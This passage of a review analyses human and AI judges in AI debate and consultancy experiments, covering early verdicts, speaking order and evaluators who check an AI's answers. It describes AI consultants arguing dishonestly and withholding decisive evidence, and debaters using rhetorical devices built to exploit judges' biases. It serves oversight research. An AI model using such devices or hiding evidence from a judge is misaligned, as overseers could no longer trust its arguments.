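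In the captain's debate, a judge who enters "A, 70%" after round one is like an investigator naming a suspect. The judge could instead record that the captain cursed at the fuel gauge, but that the quotation doesn't include how much fuel he had, which is more like an examiner's first reading. This note leaves the verdict open, and the judge can check debater A's later paraphrases against it.

The evidence that sequential unmasking protects against bias is weaker than the evidence for O'Brien's finding. It comes mostly from experiments in which background information swayed people, and much less from trials of the procedure itself. Laboratories can't easily use casework to count the errors the procedure prevents, because they rarely learn for certain who left a trace. The procedure could also preserve some errors, since an examiner who misreads the sample at the start has recorded the mistake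 and must justify changing it.

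## AI debates and consultancies in which judges record a first verdict

O'Brien, like Engel and colleagues, asked only some participants for an early verdict. In three experiments on debate and consultancy, every participant gave one. Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used questions about unfamiliar science. The early answers served as a baseline, and they also show how often people abandon an answer they have recorded.

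### What the judges had put on record

In most sessions of the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people played both the debaters and the judge. The nineteen participants, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Judges had little basis for a first guess because they hadn't read the story, and in 91% of the debates their first probability was between 45% and 55%. A judge who enters 50% has made little commitment. Her later entries could commit her more, because the debaters saw them, but only the last one counted towards her score. Michael and colleagues list the absence of strong existing views as a limitation of their study.

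Rahman and colleagues looked for a subject on which people do have such views. They surveyed 650 Americans about the pandemic and ended up with 68 judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. In each session the judge read a claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds followed in which the language model GPT-4o acted either as a single consultant or as both debaters, and the judge had to write a comment or question in every round. The judge then answered again and explained the decision. The judges completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates that passed a quality check.

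The judges' outlook on the pandemic predicted their first answers surprisingly poorly. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right on 64% of the claims and sceptical judges on 62%. So we should distinguish a judge's outlook from her recorded verdict on a particular claim. For example, a judge who trusts masks may well wrongly mark the claim about cloth masks false.

Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific developments that most people know little about. Their analysis covers 507 people, although the published group sizes add up to 493. Each person judged a single debate or consultancy. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in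 the 1970s, holding back an existing market, and the other was that the government had funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The debater with the false statement had to maintain throughout that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

These judges had recorded answers twice before they read any arguments. But their specific answers were right slightly less than half the time, and in the main debate group their average confidence was 58 out of 100. Many of them must have been guessing, which would have made it easy for them to change their answers. The COVID-19 experiment is probably the hardest test of the three, since at least some of its judges cared about the subject.

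### How often judges changed their answers

The consultancies in the COVID-19 experiment show most clearly how readily judges abandon a recorded answer, because the consultant's side didn't depend on that answer. Judges abandoned their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which the consultant argued against it, and in 31 of the 225 (14%) in which the consultant argued for it (counts calculated from the accuracy figures that Rahman and colleagues report).

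Sixty percent of the judges who heard three rounds of argument against their recorded answer abandoned it. That is hard to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' statement that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance".

The judges in the 14% dropped their first answer even though they had heard only the case for it. Some presumably saw through a bad argument, since judges dropped wrong first answers more often than right ones (19% against 10%). Others may have been unsure at first and guessed differently the second time. If so, some of the switches in the opposing sessions would also have happened without persuasion.

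The consultant opposed 223 of the judges' first answers, 140 of which were right. Judges gave up 71 of these right answers and 62 of the 83 wrong ones, so their accuracy on these questions fell from 63% to 59%. As in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with the lines, they would have done better to keep the answers they had recorded.

Judges changed their answers in 26% of debates and 37% of all consultancies. Separating the first answers that were right from those that were wrong changes how we interpret this difference, which on its own could suggest that judges in debates were more attached to their first answers. We again calculated the counts below from published percentages. The debate figures for unfamiliar science combine all 324 people who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered the same question again.

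| Experiment and protocol | Wrong first answers given up | Right first answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Unfamiliar science, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Unfamiliar science, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate was no better than consultancy at getting judges to drop a wrong answer. Its advantage was that judges more often kept a right answer, presumably because one of the debaters defended it. Debate judges switched less mostly because they kept right answers, so the switching rate alone could mislead a protocol designer into thinking they were too committed to their first verdicts.

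In both experiments, judges became more accurate after debate and slightly less accurate after consultancy. In the COVID-19 experiment, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. In the main debate group of Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The accuracy of their 80 consultancy judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

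Both comparisons between the protocols have weaknesses. All 68 of the COVID-19 judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges were therefore more practised and, on average, more careful. Carro and colleagues used different people for each protocol, but their groups are so small that the difference in final accuracy (57.6% against 48.8%) could easily be due to chance. The difference in the share of right answers that people gave up (16% against 44%) is much less likely to be.

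### Outlook and confidence

Carro and colleagues also recorded judges' general beliefs, and in their main debate group, debate appears to have most helped the people whose general belief was false. The 45 people with a false belief went from 20% right to 44%, while the 47 with a true one went from 62% to 70%. If being on record makes people stubborn, we might expect the reverse, because the effect should be worst where the recorded answer fits a wider belief.

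But the first group had more wrong answers to give up. Of its 45 members, 36 began with a wrong specific answer, and 13 of those (36%) gave it up. In the other group, only 18 people began with a wrong answer, and six (33%) gave it up. With such small numbers the true rates could differ quite a bit, and none of the changes within a group is statistically reliable after correction. Still, there is no sign here that a false general belief made people less likely to give up a false specific answer. People with a false general belief did end up wrong more often than right, because most of them started out wrong and only about a third gave up their answer.

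Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 percentage points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points). Both groups gained seven points from debate, so the difference comes almost entirely from the consultancies. With a consultant, sceptical judges improved from 59% to 64%, while mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, having given in to opposing consultants more often (in 66% of sessions, against 52% for sceptical judges). A test of whether outlook changed the effect of the protocol was not significant (p = 0.13), so the difference may be due to chance rather than, for example, sceptics being used to distrusting experts.

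Judges seemed less likely to abandon a wrong first answer if they were confident in it. In the COVID-19 debates, they gave up 62% of the wrong answers in which they had low confidence (up to 40), 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence (above 70). The drop was smaller in the consultancies, from 54% to 42%. Carro and colleagues found something similar when they split their debate judges by initial confidence. The less confident half gained about four or five points more than the more confident half. The gap was similar at other thresholds but never statistically significant.

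A commitment effect isn't needed to explain any of this. A judge who is 90% sure of her answer should change it only for evidence stronger than 9 to 1, while one who is 60% sure needs only 1.5 to 1. Confident judges should therefore switch less often even if they never wrote anything down. The interesting case would be a confident judge who moves less than her own confidence warrants, but we can't identify one from these two experiments because their confidence ratings aren't probabilities. A judge choosing between two answers should be at least 50% sure of her choice, but the scale started at 0, and the entire low band in the COVID-19 experiment lies below 50. A judge who enters 30 seems to mean that she is guessing, and there is no obvious way to convert that into log odds.

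Judges also became more confident in answers they kept. Mainstream judges who stayed wrong through a consultancy gained 20 points of confidence on average, twice as much as those who stayed wrong through a debate. The consultants' arguments could explain this gain without any attachment to the first answer, because in 39 of the 48 consultancies in which a mainstream judge stayed wrong, the consultant had argued for her wrong answer (calculated from the same figures as before). In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 with a consultant, even though the judges ended up right less than half the time. With a debate it rose from 58 to 68.

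### Probabilities entered every round

The judges in Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment gave a new probability every round, so their data come closest to showing how judges make up their minds over time. They were 84% accurate in debates between people and 74% accurate in consultancies with a person (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, and the experiment did not detect a difference.

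Each debate that ended in a wrong verdict was tagged with its likely causes. In 25% of these debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had stopped right after switching her preferred answer. These percentages are based on few cases. An error rate of 16% over 154 debates means about 24 mistakes, so the two groups contain about six debates and two debates.

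The six early stops are the closest the study comes to showing harm from deciding too soon. However, Michael and colleagues tagged only the debates that went wrong, and don't say how many correct ones also ended after one round. If a quarter of the correct debates did, stopping early did no harm. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so short ones can't have been rare. The two late switches are a different failure, in which judges abandoned their earlier answer, perhaps too readily, and then left no time for a reply.

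Judges can also stop early for reasons other than attachment to an answer. When Michael and colleagues set the penalty for an extra round, they estimated that a judge at 90% confidence should continue even if another round would raise her confidence by only two percentage points. Judges often stopped anyway. The researchers suspected that the penalty did not account for the effort of reading and answering another round.

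The judges' scores suggest that they moved too far from their first number, at least in consultancies. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always enters 74% for her answer gains 0.17 bits per question over someone who enters 50% and leaves it there. In the human consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time but gained only about 0.01 bits a round over an average of four rounds. They lost the rest by being too sure of themselves when they were wrong, and their interim entries were overconfident too. This counts against the idea that judges stay anchored on their first entry. They may still have clung to a leaning from round one or two, since the initial 50% was not really an opinion.

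One of the published transcripts shows a judge abandoning such a leaning. The question was why a Russian spy in the story sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge started at 50% and moved to 70% for the wrong answer after the opening statements, because the other debater had not mentioned any arms. That debater objected that a passage already quoted referred to a cache of small arms. The judge conceded the point, moved to 60% for the right answer, and finished at 99% one round later.

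In this case it helped that the debaters could see the verdict and the reason for it. The judge had misread a quotation, and the debater disadvantaged by the mistake noticed at once. But Michael and colleagues chose the transcript because it was interesting, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

A consultancy on the same question ended in a wrong verdict, though the judge showed no sign of commitment to an earlier probability. The judge heard eleven speeches from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer and entered 50% after most of them. The judge's probability for that answer rose to 70%, returned to 50%, dipped to 46% and ended at 60%, with a remark that the consultant might be hiding evidence. The judge erred because nobody in the conversation had a reason to bring up the decisive passage. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, judges failed to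 extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

### Answering a third time

In two of the groups studied by Carro and colleagues, judges answered before and after the debate, then discussed it and answered again. In one of these groups, 127 people met in online rooms of two to four, where a coordinator kept the conversation going for three to ten minutes. Eighty of the 127 were right before the discussion and 79 were right afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

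Only 13 of the 127 judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 28 who had changed it after reading the debate. This drop is consistent with two explanations. The judges had already answered the same question twice, so a commitment effect might have built up. They also had much less to learn, because everyone in the room had read the same debate and even a perfectly open-minded judge would not expect the others to add much.

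In the other group, 105 people each talked to two AI judges, one assigned to each answer. Fifty-seven were right before the conversation and 60 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Counting votes seemed to work better. Carro and colleagues simulated votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and taking each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, the figures were 46% and 65%. Both gains were statistically significant, but the 127 judges who held discussions had not gained significantly from reading their debate (52% to 63%, p = 0.12).

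I would not make much of the contrast, because most of it is arithmetic.

 If three independent judges are each right with probability $p$, their majority is right with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

which pushes any figure away from 50%. Judges who are right 46% of the time have a majority that is right 44% of the time, and at 59% the majority reaches 63%. So an improvement of 13 points in individual judges, which is what these 216 people achieved, turns into one of about 19 points for their majorities, and that is almost exactly the gain that Carro and colleagues report. The final accuracy of simple voting was also practically the same as that of the people who had talked (62.5% against 62.2%). Voting makes good use of opinions that the debate has already changed, and it's cheaper than a discussion that changes none.

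### AI judges with an assigned belief

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so the researchers wrote a true or a false general belief into the instructions. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right specific answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. Debate moved this model slightly further towards the belief it had been given, though neither shift was significant on its own. Human judges with a false general belief instead improved, from 20% to 44%.

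Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.2 with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%, while GPT-4o rose from 18% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%. The verdicts of some small open models depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma judges with a true belief were right 72% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 20% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

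The stubborn models are not good evidence of commitment, because a model that sticks to a false belief may just be following its instruction to answer from the assigned point of view. The models were also told to revise that view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues point out that a model may find these two instructions in conflict.

The AI judges also changed their answers in group discussion, more often when they were outnumbered. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were outnumbered after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, the figures were 54% and 5%. Outnumbered judges who were right changed their answer at least as often as those who were wrong, so discussion favored the majority's answer whether or not it was correct.

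To imitate people more closely, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and pandemic beliefs of each human judge. The simulated judges agreed with the real ones in about two thirds of debates and were more accurate, at up to 78.5% compared with 70.1% for the humans. That may be good for automated oversight, but it makes them poor substitutes for people in a study of commitment. Such a study measures how far arguments change a judge's belief, and the models differ in this both from people and from one another.

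### The missing comparison group

None of the three experiments had a group of human judges who recorded nothing before the arguments, so their results can't be used to estimate a commitment effect. The COVID-19 judges gave up 45% of their wrong first impressions in debate. If they would have given up 60% without being asked to record them, then recording lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, but the published figures would be the same. They would also be the same if recording had made the judges more willing to reconsider.

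Recording a first verdict doesn't prevent judges from changing it. In two experiments with quite different subjects, judges changed between a third and a half of their wrong first answers after the arguments. Neither experiment had a comparison group, but an effect strong enough to make debate pointless would have shown up anyway.

The gap is understandable. Earlier researchers often measured judges' prior knowledge by having some of them answer without a debate. Carro and colleagues instead asked the same judges twice so that they could count how many corrected a wrong answer or abandoned a right one, which meant that every judge recorded an answer before the debate.

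One of their groups comes a little closer to what we need. These 89 people answered a specific question and read a debate about it, then answered a different question on the same general topic, so they had no earlier answer to that second question to defend. They got it right 58.4% of the time, against 57.6% for the people who answered the same question twice. The difference is 0.8 points, give or take about 14. More importantly, the 89 had not read any arguments about the question they finally answered. This should have made them less accurate, which could have masked a benefit from having no earlier answer on record. They had also recorded their general belief, so they weren't entirely free of commitments.

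We also cannot isolate the effect of letting debaters see the judge's verdicts by comparing these experiments. Debaters saw the judge's probabilities in the study by Michael and colleagues and did not see the judge's first answers in the study by Carro and colleagues, but the studies also had different judges, questions, debaters and rules.

Asking only a random half of the judges for a first answer would fill the gap, but the effect would be hard to detect. The researchers won't know who in the other half started out wrong, so they can compare only the final accuracy of the two halves, and commitment makes judges more likely to keep right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose half the judges start out wrong, and recording a first answer makes people ten percentage points less likely to give up a wrong answer and five points less likely to give up a right one. Overall accuracy would fall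 by only 2.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the researchers would need roughly 6,000 judges in each half, more than ten times as many people as Carro and colleagues had in their whole study.

The experiment would need far fewer judges if it used questions that most people initially get wrong. If 80% of judges start out wrong, the same two effects lower accuracy by seven points, and about 800 judges in each half would be enough. Such judges exist: in the main debate group, people with a false general belief were wrong about the specific question 80% of the time. The researchers would have to identify them without having them state their views just before the debate, perhaps by surveying them some weeks earlier, much as Rahman and colleagues screened their participants for views on the pandemic.

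## AI debates judged only at the end, and the effect of speaking first

In the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, each of 369 judges read one complete debate about a detective story and could give a verdict only after the last turn. The results can't be compared directly with those of experiments that also recorded an early verdict, because the debates and questions differ too much. But they bear on whether early speeches still have an advantage when judges haven't recorded an early verdict.

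### What the judges read

The experiment used four stories with published solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. The judges never saw the stories.

Each debate had six turns. Both sides first retold the case using facts that suited them, then argued for their accusation, then gave a rebuttal. The same side went first at every stage, so the other side had the last word. A countdown on each turn kept judges from skipping ahead, though they could look back at earlier turns. Each debate was roughly 600 to 830 words long (calculated from the countdown times). Judges earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

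Liu and colleagues made one plain debate for each story and 64 altered versions with the same openings, in which one side used a rhetorical device meant to exploit a bias. That side might keep returning to one favoured reason (their version of anchoring), argue at greater length, use technical-sounding language or reason fallaciously. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of the altered versions, and the other side used it in the rest.

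The opponent's turns also stayed the same as in the plain debate. This kept the comparison clean, but the opponent could never object to the device, as a real debater would have reason to do. The experiment therefore measured how well these devices work when nobody warns the judge about them.

### How far the devices moved verdicts

The main analysis is a regression that predicts the log odds of a judge picking the first speaker. Its only predictor is +1 if the first speaker used a device, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). That shift is half the difference between the last two rows below.

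| Debate | Judges | Picked the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 72 | 71% |
| First speaker used a device | 148 | 67% |
| Second speaker used a device | 149 | 50% |

The raw percentages suggest that a device helped only second speakers, although the regression assumes that it helps both speakers equally. First speakers did no better with a device than without one, while second speakers won 50% of verdicts with a device and 29% without, a gain of 21 points (rough 95% interval 8 to 34). The contrast between the speakers is less certain, because only about 18 people read each plain debate.

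Still, the second speaker's gain is evidence that judges had not made up their minds early. The second speaker used the device only in the fourth and sixth turns, after the judge had read both openings and the first speaker's argument, and changing those turns changed many verdicts.

Liu and colleagues screened the devices by having six language models judge every altered debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the side with the device and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. An unscreened device would probably have moved people less. However, the screening used no human verdicts, so it can't have produced the effect on people by chance. The screening also resembles training, which would strengthen whatever moved the judge.

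The estimated shift for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but it was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.4 to 20.4). Only 74 judges read a debate with this device. The estimates for the other three devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with no sign of a difference among the four (p = 0.96). So the experiment doesn't show that anchoring works, or that its effect differs from that of extra length or technical language.

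This anchor is also unusual because it came late, whereas the anchors in the experiments with court judges came before people had formed an opinion. The debater began stressing its favoured reason in turn three or four, when the judge had already read both sides' versions of the facts and might have been leaning towards one. The device therefore tests the effect of emphasis and repetition more than the effect of what comes first.

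Recognising a device may have helped some judges resist it. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using a device picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges who read an altered debate. But they identified the side after giving their verdicts, so they may have called it biased because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of the judges who read an unaltered debate also reported noticing biased behaviour.

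### Were judges better when the truth came first?

The difference in accuracy between speaking orders was larger than the effect of any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If order caused this difference, waiting until the end to give a verdict did not prevent a strong advantage for the first speaker.

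Liu and colleagues never reversed the speaking order within a story. They describe the order as balanced because the culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. The 63% therefore comes entirely from the stories about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and the 41% from those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. The difference could be due to the truth being easier to see in the quarterback and necklace debates, rather than to speaking order.

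Two sets of figures that Liu and colleagues published for other purposes help to check this: how readers of the full stories voted on the mystery website, and how the six language models judged the plain debates. The website percentages below are calculated from the published votes, and the human accuracy figures cover only the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Readers' guilty votes for the culprit rather than the rival | Language models right | Human judges right |
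|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| Necklace | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| Briefcase | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| Trophy | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

Neither check suggests that the last two stories were harder. Readers of the full text did about equally well on both pairs, and the language models did somewhat better on the second. This makes the order explanation more plausible than it would be from the human verdicts alone.

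The checks have weaknesses, though. The website's readers had the whole story, while the judges had only the facts the debaters chose to mention. The language models may have an order bias of their own, since they picked the first speaker in only nine of 24 verdicts on the plain debates.

The judges' explanations also suggest that the two pairs of stories differed in their evidence. Of the 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the rest, and 53 of the 56 had read about the quarterback or the necklace. In the necklace story, marks left by pointed heels in a bedroom carpet implicated the culprit. Of the judges of that story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who relied on something else. The evidence in the briefcase story is largely the manner of two railway porters, which is much harder to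 interpret. The debates in which the truth came first may therefore have given judges better evidence for it.

The reported significance of the order effect (p < 0.001) assumes that the 369 judges are independent tests of speaking order. They are independent tests of how people respond to these particular debates, but speaking order could have gone either way in only four stories. Among the judges who explained their choice, the first speaker won 72%, 66%, 71% and 49% of verdicts in those stories. The average is about 64%, with a rough 95% interval of 48% to 81% if the stories are treated as the sample. A first-speaker advantage is a reasonable guess, but the data don't establish one.

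Reversing the speaking order for half the judges of each story would show whether the order affected judgments in these debates. If the true gap is 22 points, the test would need only about 170 judges for an 80% chance of detecting it. The speeches would also need little rewriting, because the debaters responded to fixed summaries of each other's claims instead of to the actual speeches.

Another reason for caution is that the judges were right only 51% of the time overall, and no more often in the plain debates. Even those who gave one of the top two confidence ratings were right less than half the time. When the evidence in a debate leaves judges close to guessing, a small push from speaking order or style can change many verdicts. The same push would matter less in a debate that gave judges good reasons to choose one side.

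### An advantage for the second speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order effect with an AI judge. Four language models debated 145 moral and opinion questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Each debater had three turns, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner. In the sequential version, the second debater read the first debater's new argument before writing its own.

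There were 290 sequential debates for each of the six model pairings, so the second debater should have won about 145 per pairing if order made no difference. The second debater won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings.

The second debater in this format has an extra chance to reply as well as the last word. In the detective debates, by contrast, going second gave almost no advantage. The instructions barred both sides from rebutting each other in their main arguments, and neither could introduce new evidence in the rebuttals. Both findings could be correct if speaking second helps only when it lets a debater answer more of the opponent's case.

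However, this result may come from how Carro and colleagues assigned sides in 2025 rather than from speaking order. The first debater chose which answer to defend, and the second had to defend the other one. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own usual answer. For example, a model that normally put duty before retribution read that the judge was inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the answer such a judge would favour.

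But the real judge received no such persona and was told to be objective. First debaters were therefore often defending an answer they would normally reject, and another language model might well reject it too. On average, the judge picked the same answer in 86% of the sequential debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. When the verdict depends that much on the answer, second debaters will win more often simply because they are left with the more popular one.

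The researchers repeated each debate with the other model going first, which they expected to remove any effect of assignment. But if both models preferred the same answer, the first speaker would defend it both times, so an effect could remain. A cleaner test would randomly assign each model an answer and keep it fixed while reversing the speaking order.

In their 2026 experiment with people on unfamiliar science, Carro and colleagues cited this finding as a reason to avoid sequential debate. They had both debaters write at the same time in each round and swapped the order in which the arguments appeared.

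### Human judges and randomised order

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about a short story that the debaters could read. The debaters wrote simultaneously over three rounds and could support their claims with verified quotations. The researchers randomised answer positions for human judges. In the static version, the judge read the finished transcript and answered once. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

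The 88% accuracy is an average over both positions, so it doesn't show whether the first answer had an advantage, but it does limit how large one could have been. If each position held the correct answer half the time and judges were right every time it came first, they would still have been right 76% of the time when it came second. The gap was therefore at most 24 points, well below the 43-point gap in the plain detective debates.

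The average could easily hide a smaller effect. The overall gap in the detective debates, 63% against 41%, is about 1.3 bits in log odds. The same difference around an average of 88% would give about 93% when the truth came first and 84% when it came second. Most judges would be right either way, but training would still reward a debater that could exploit the order.

Khan and colleagues also ran an interactive version, in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Accuracy was the same as in the static version. A judge's comments may reveal which way she is leaning, so this is weak evidence that letting debaters know her opinion does little harm. But commenting differs from entering a verdict, and a benefit from asking good questions could have offset any harm from revealing a leaning. The 21 judges were also practised, and the researchers had selected them partly for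 the quality of their explanations.

After debates, the judges were less confident than their accuracy warranted. If they had privately settled on an answer and then read later speeches as supporting it, they should have been overconfident. This is only weak evidence against such a bias, because judges had to keep their confidence between 5% and 95%, which prevented extreme answers.

Two earlier experiments found no benefit from short debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed 194 online workers a long passage for 90 seconds, alongside human-written arguments for two answers. The workers were no more accurate with the arguments and supporting quotations than with the quotations alone. The two arguments appeared side by side, so the experiment didn't impose a reading order.

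Every ten extra words in an argument raised the chance that workers chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points. The estimated effect of length in the detective debates was in the same direction.

The writers had produced their arguments independently, and the researchers thought that direct replies might be needed. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. People again performed about as well without any arguments. The first round hadn't improved their accuracy either, and counter-arguments that mislead as often as they help would leave accuracy unchanged even if people took them seriously. The result therefore doesn't prove that people ignored the rebuttals because they had already decided.

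### What a withheld verdict rules out

The detective judges gave no interim answers, so none of the reported effects can come from wanting to stay consistent with a recorded verdict or from reluctance to reverse one in front of the debaters. The judges also could not stop early after a persuasive opening. If the first-speaker advantage is real, it must therefore have some other cause.

Judges may have privately leaned toward one side early on, which could explain the effect of speaking first. They knew that they would have to choose a side, and the openings gave them two competing versions of the case. In Miller and colleagues' gambling experiment, the order of the facts influenced people's final choices even when nobody had asked them which option was leading. Judges could also have interpreted everything else to fit the first retelling of the case. Hogarth and Einhorn's model would also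 predict primacy if these debates count as short and simple, because judges answered only once, at the end.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how judges were leaning before the end, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had no group that gave an early verdict on the same debates, so we can't tell whether withholding the verdict made judges more open to late evidence, less open to it, or neither.

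Researchers could study judges' early leanings by giving some judges a shortened debate, so that nobody has to answer twice. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did something similar with AI judges of code and logic problems. One version of the debate included every rebuttal, and the other stopped after a critic's first message. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the verdicts on the two versions agreed 94% to 99% of the time.

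This may have happened because the first objection was enough, not because the judges failed to listen to late speeches. In those pairings, the judges usually checked the critic's claim for themselves, and further argument gave them little else to check. With human judges, the shortened debate would need to stop before some decisive evidence, such as the line about the half-full tank in the captain's debate. The verdicts of judges who saw only the shortened debate would show how those who saw the full debate were probably leaning at that point. The difference between the two groups would show how far the tank evidence moved judges who had not recorded an earlier answer.

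## Evaluators who see an AI's answer or critique before they decide

The judges in the detective debates heard two opposing cases and did not know which one matched the AI's own answer. People who check an AI's work usually see its answer first and know that the AI tends to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge under these conditions. It used open consultancy, so deferring to the AI usually led to the correct answer, which would not have been the case if the AI's side had been assigned at random.

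### Questioning a model that is usually right

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They entered a probability for their own guess, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then entered a new probability. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer.

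Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time and their final answers 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers but rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones (calculated from the published accuracy). Rejecting answers at random would have lost three right answers for every wrong one caught. The participants did better than that, but they still lost more right answers than they gained.

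They readily moved away from their recorded guesses. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 3.8, more than the factor of 3 warranted by a source that is right three times in four. But most of them had little idea of the answer at first. Because all of them recorded a guess, the experiment can't show whether they would have moved further without one.

Participants who first read arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's answer. Their log odds (natural log) for that answer rose by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone starting at 50% would therefore end at about 74% in the first group and 83% in the second. The first group was also more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, the first group was right 73% of the time and the second 69%, a gap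 that could easily be due to chance.

Reading both arguments may have made people less biased towards the model, but a simpler explanation is that the two arguments amount to a one-round debate, so those who read them had seen a case against the model's answer, while the other group could get one only by asking. However, participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, as measured by the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that the model was usually right, so people who trusted it more scored better.

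The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer and supported the right one. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Evaluators would get fewer such clues from a more consistent model, even if it was wrong just as often.

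### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had far more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions from similar fields, and each earned at least $840. For each question they entered a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and entered a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and entered a third. GPT-4 was right on three quarters of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

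The lists didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

Research increased people's confidence in the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among the last 39 participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Between their first and third probability estimates, after 20 minutes of checking, people without the lists raised their odds on the AI's answer by an average factor of about 7 when it was right and about 3.5 when it was wrong (a rough calculation from the published averages and regressions). So they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

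Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true claims, and confirming them can be a good reason to trust it more. Suppose that 95% of the claims in right answers are true, and 80% of those in wrong answers. (These figures are invented.) Someone who is 75% sure of an answer checks five claims and finds all of them true. The odds should then rise by a factor of

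$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^5\approx 2.4$$

which takes her to 88%. A third of wrong answers would pass this test, so an unbiased evaluator would often become surer of a wrong answer.

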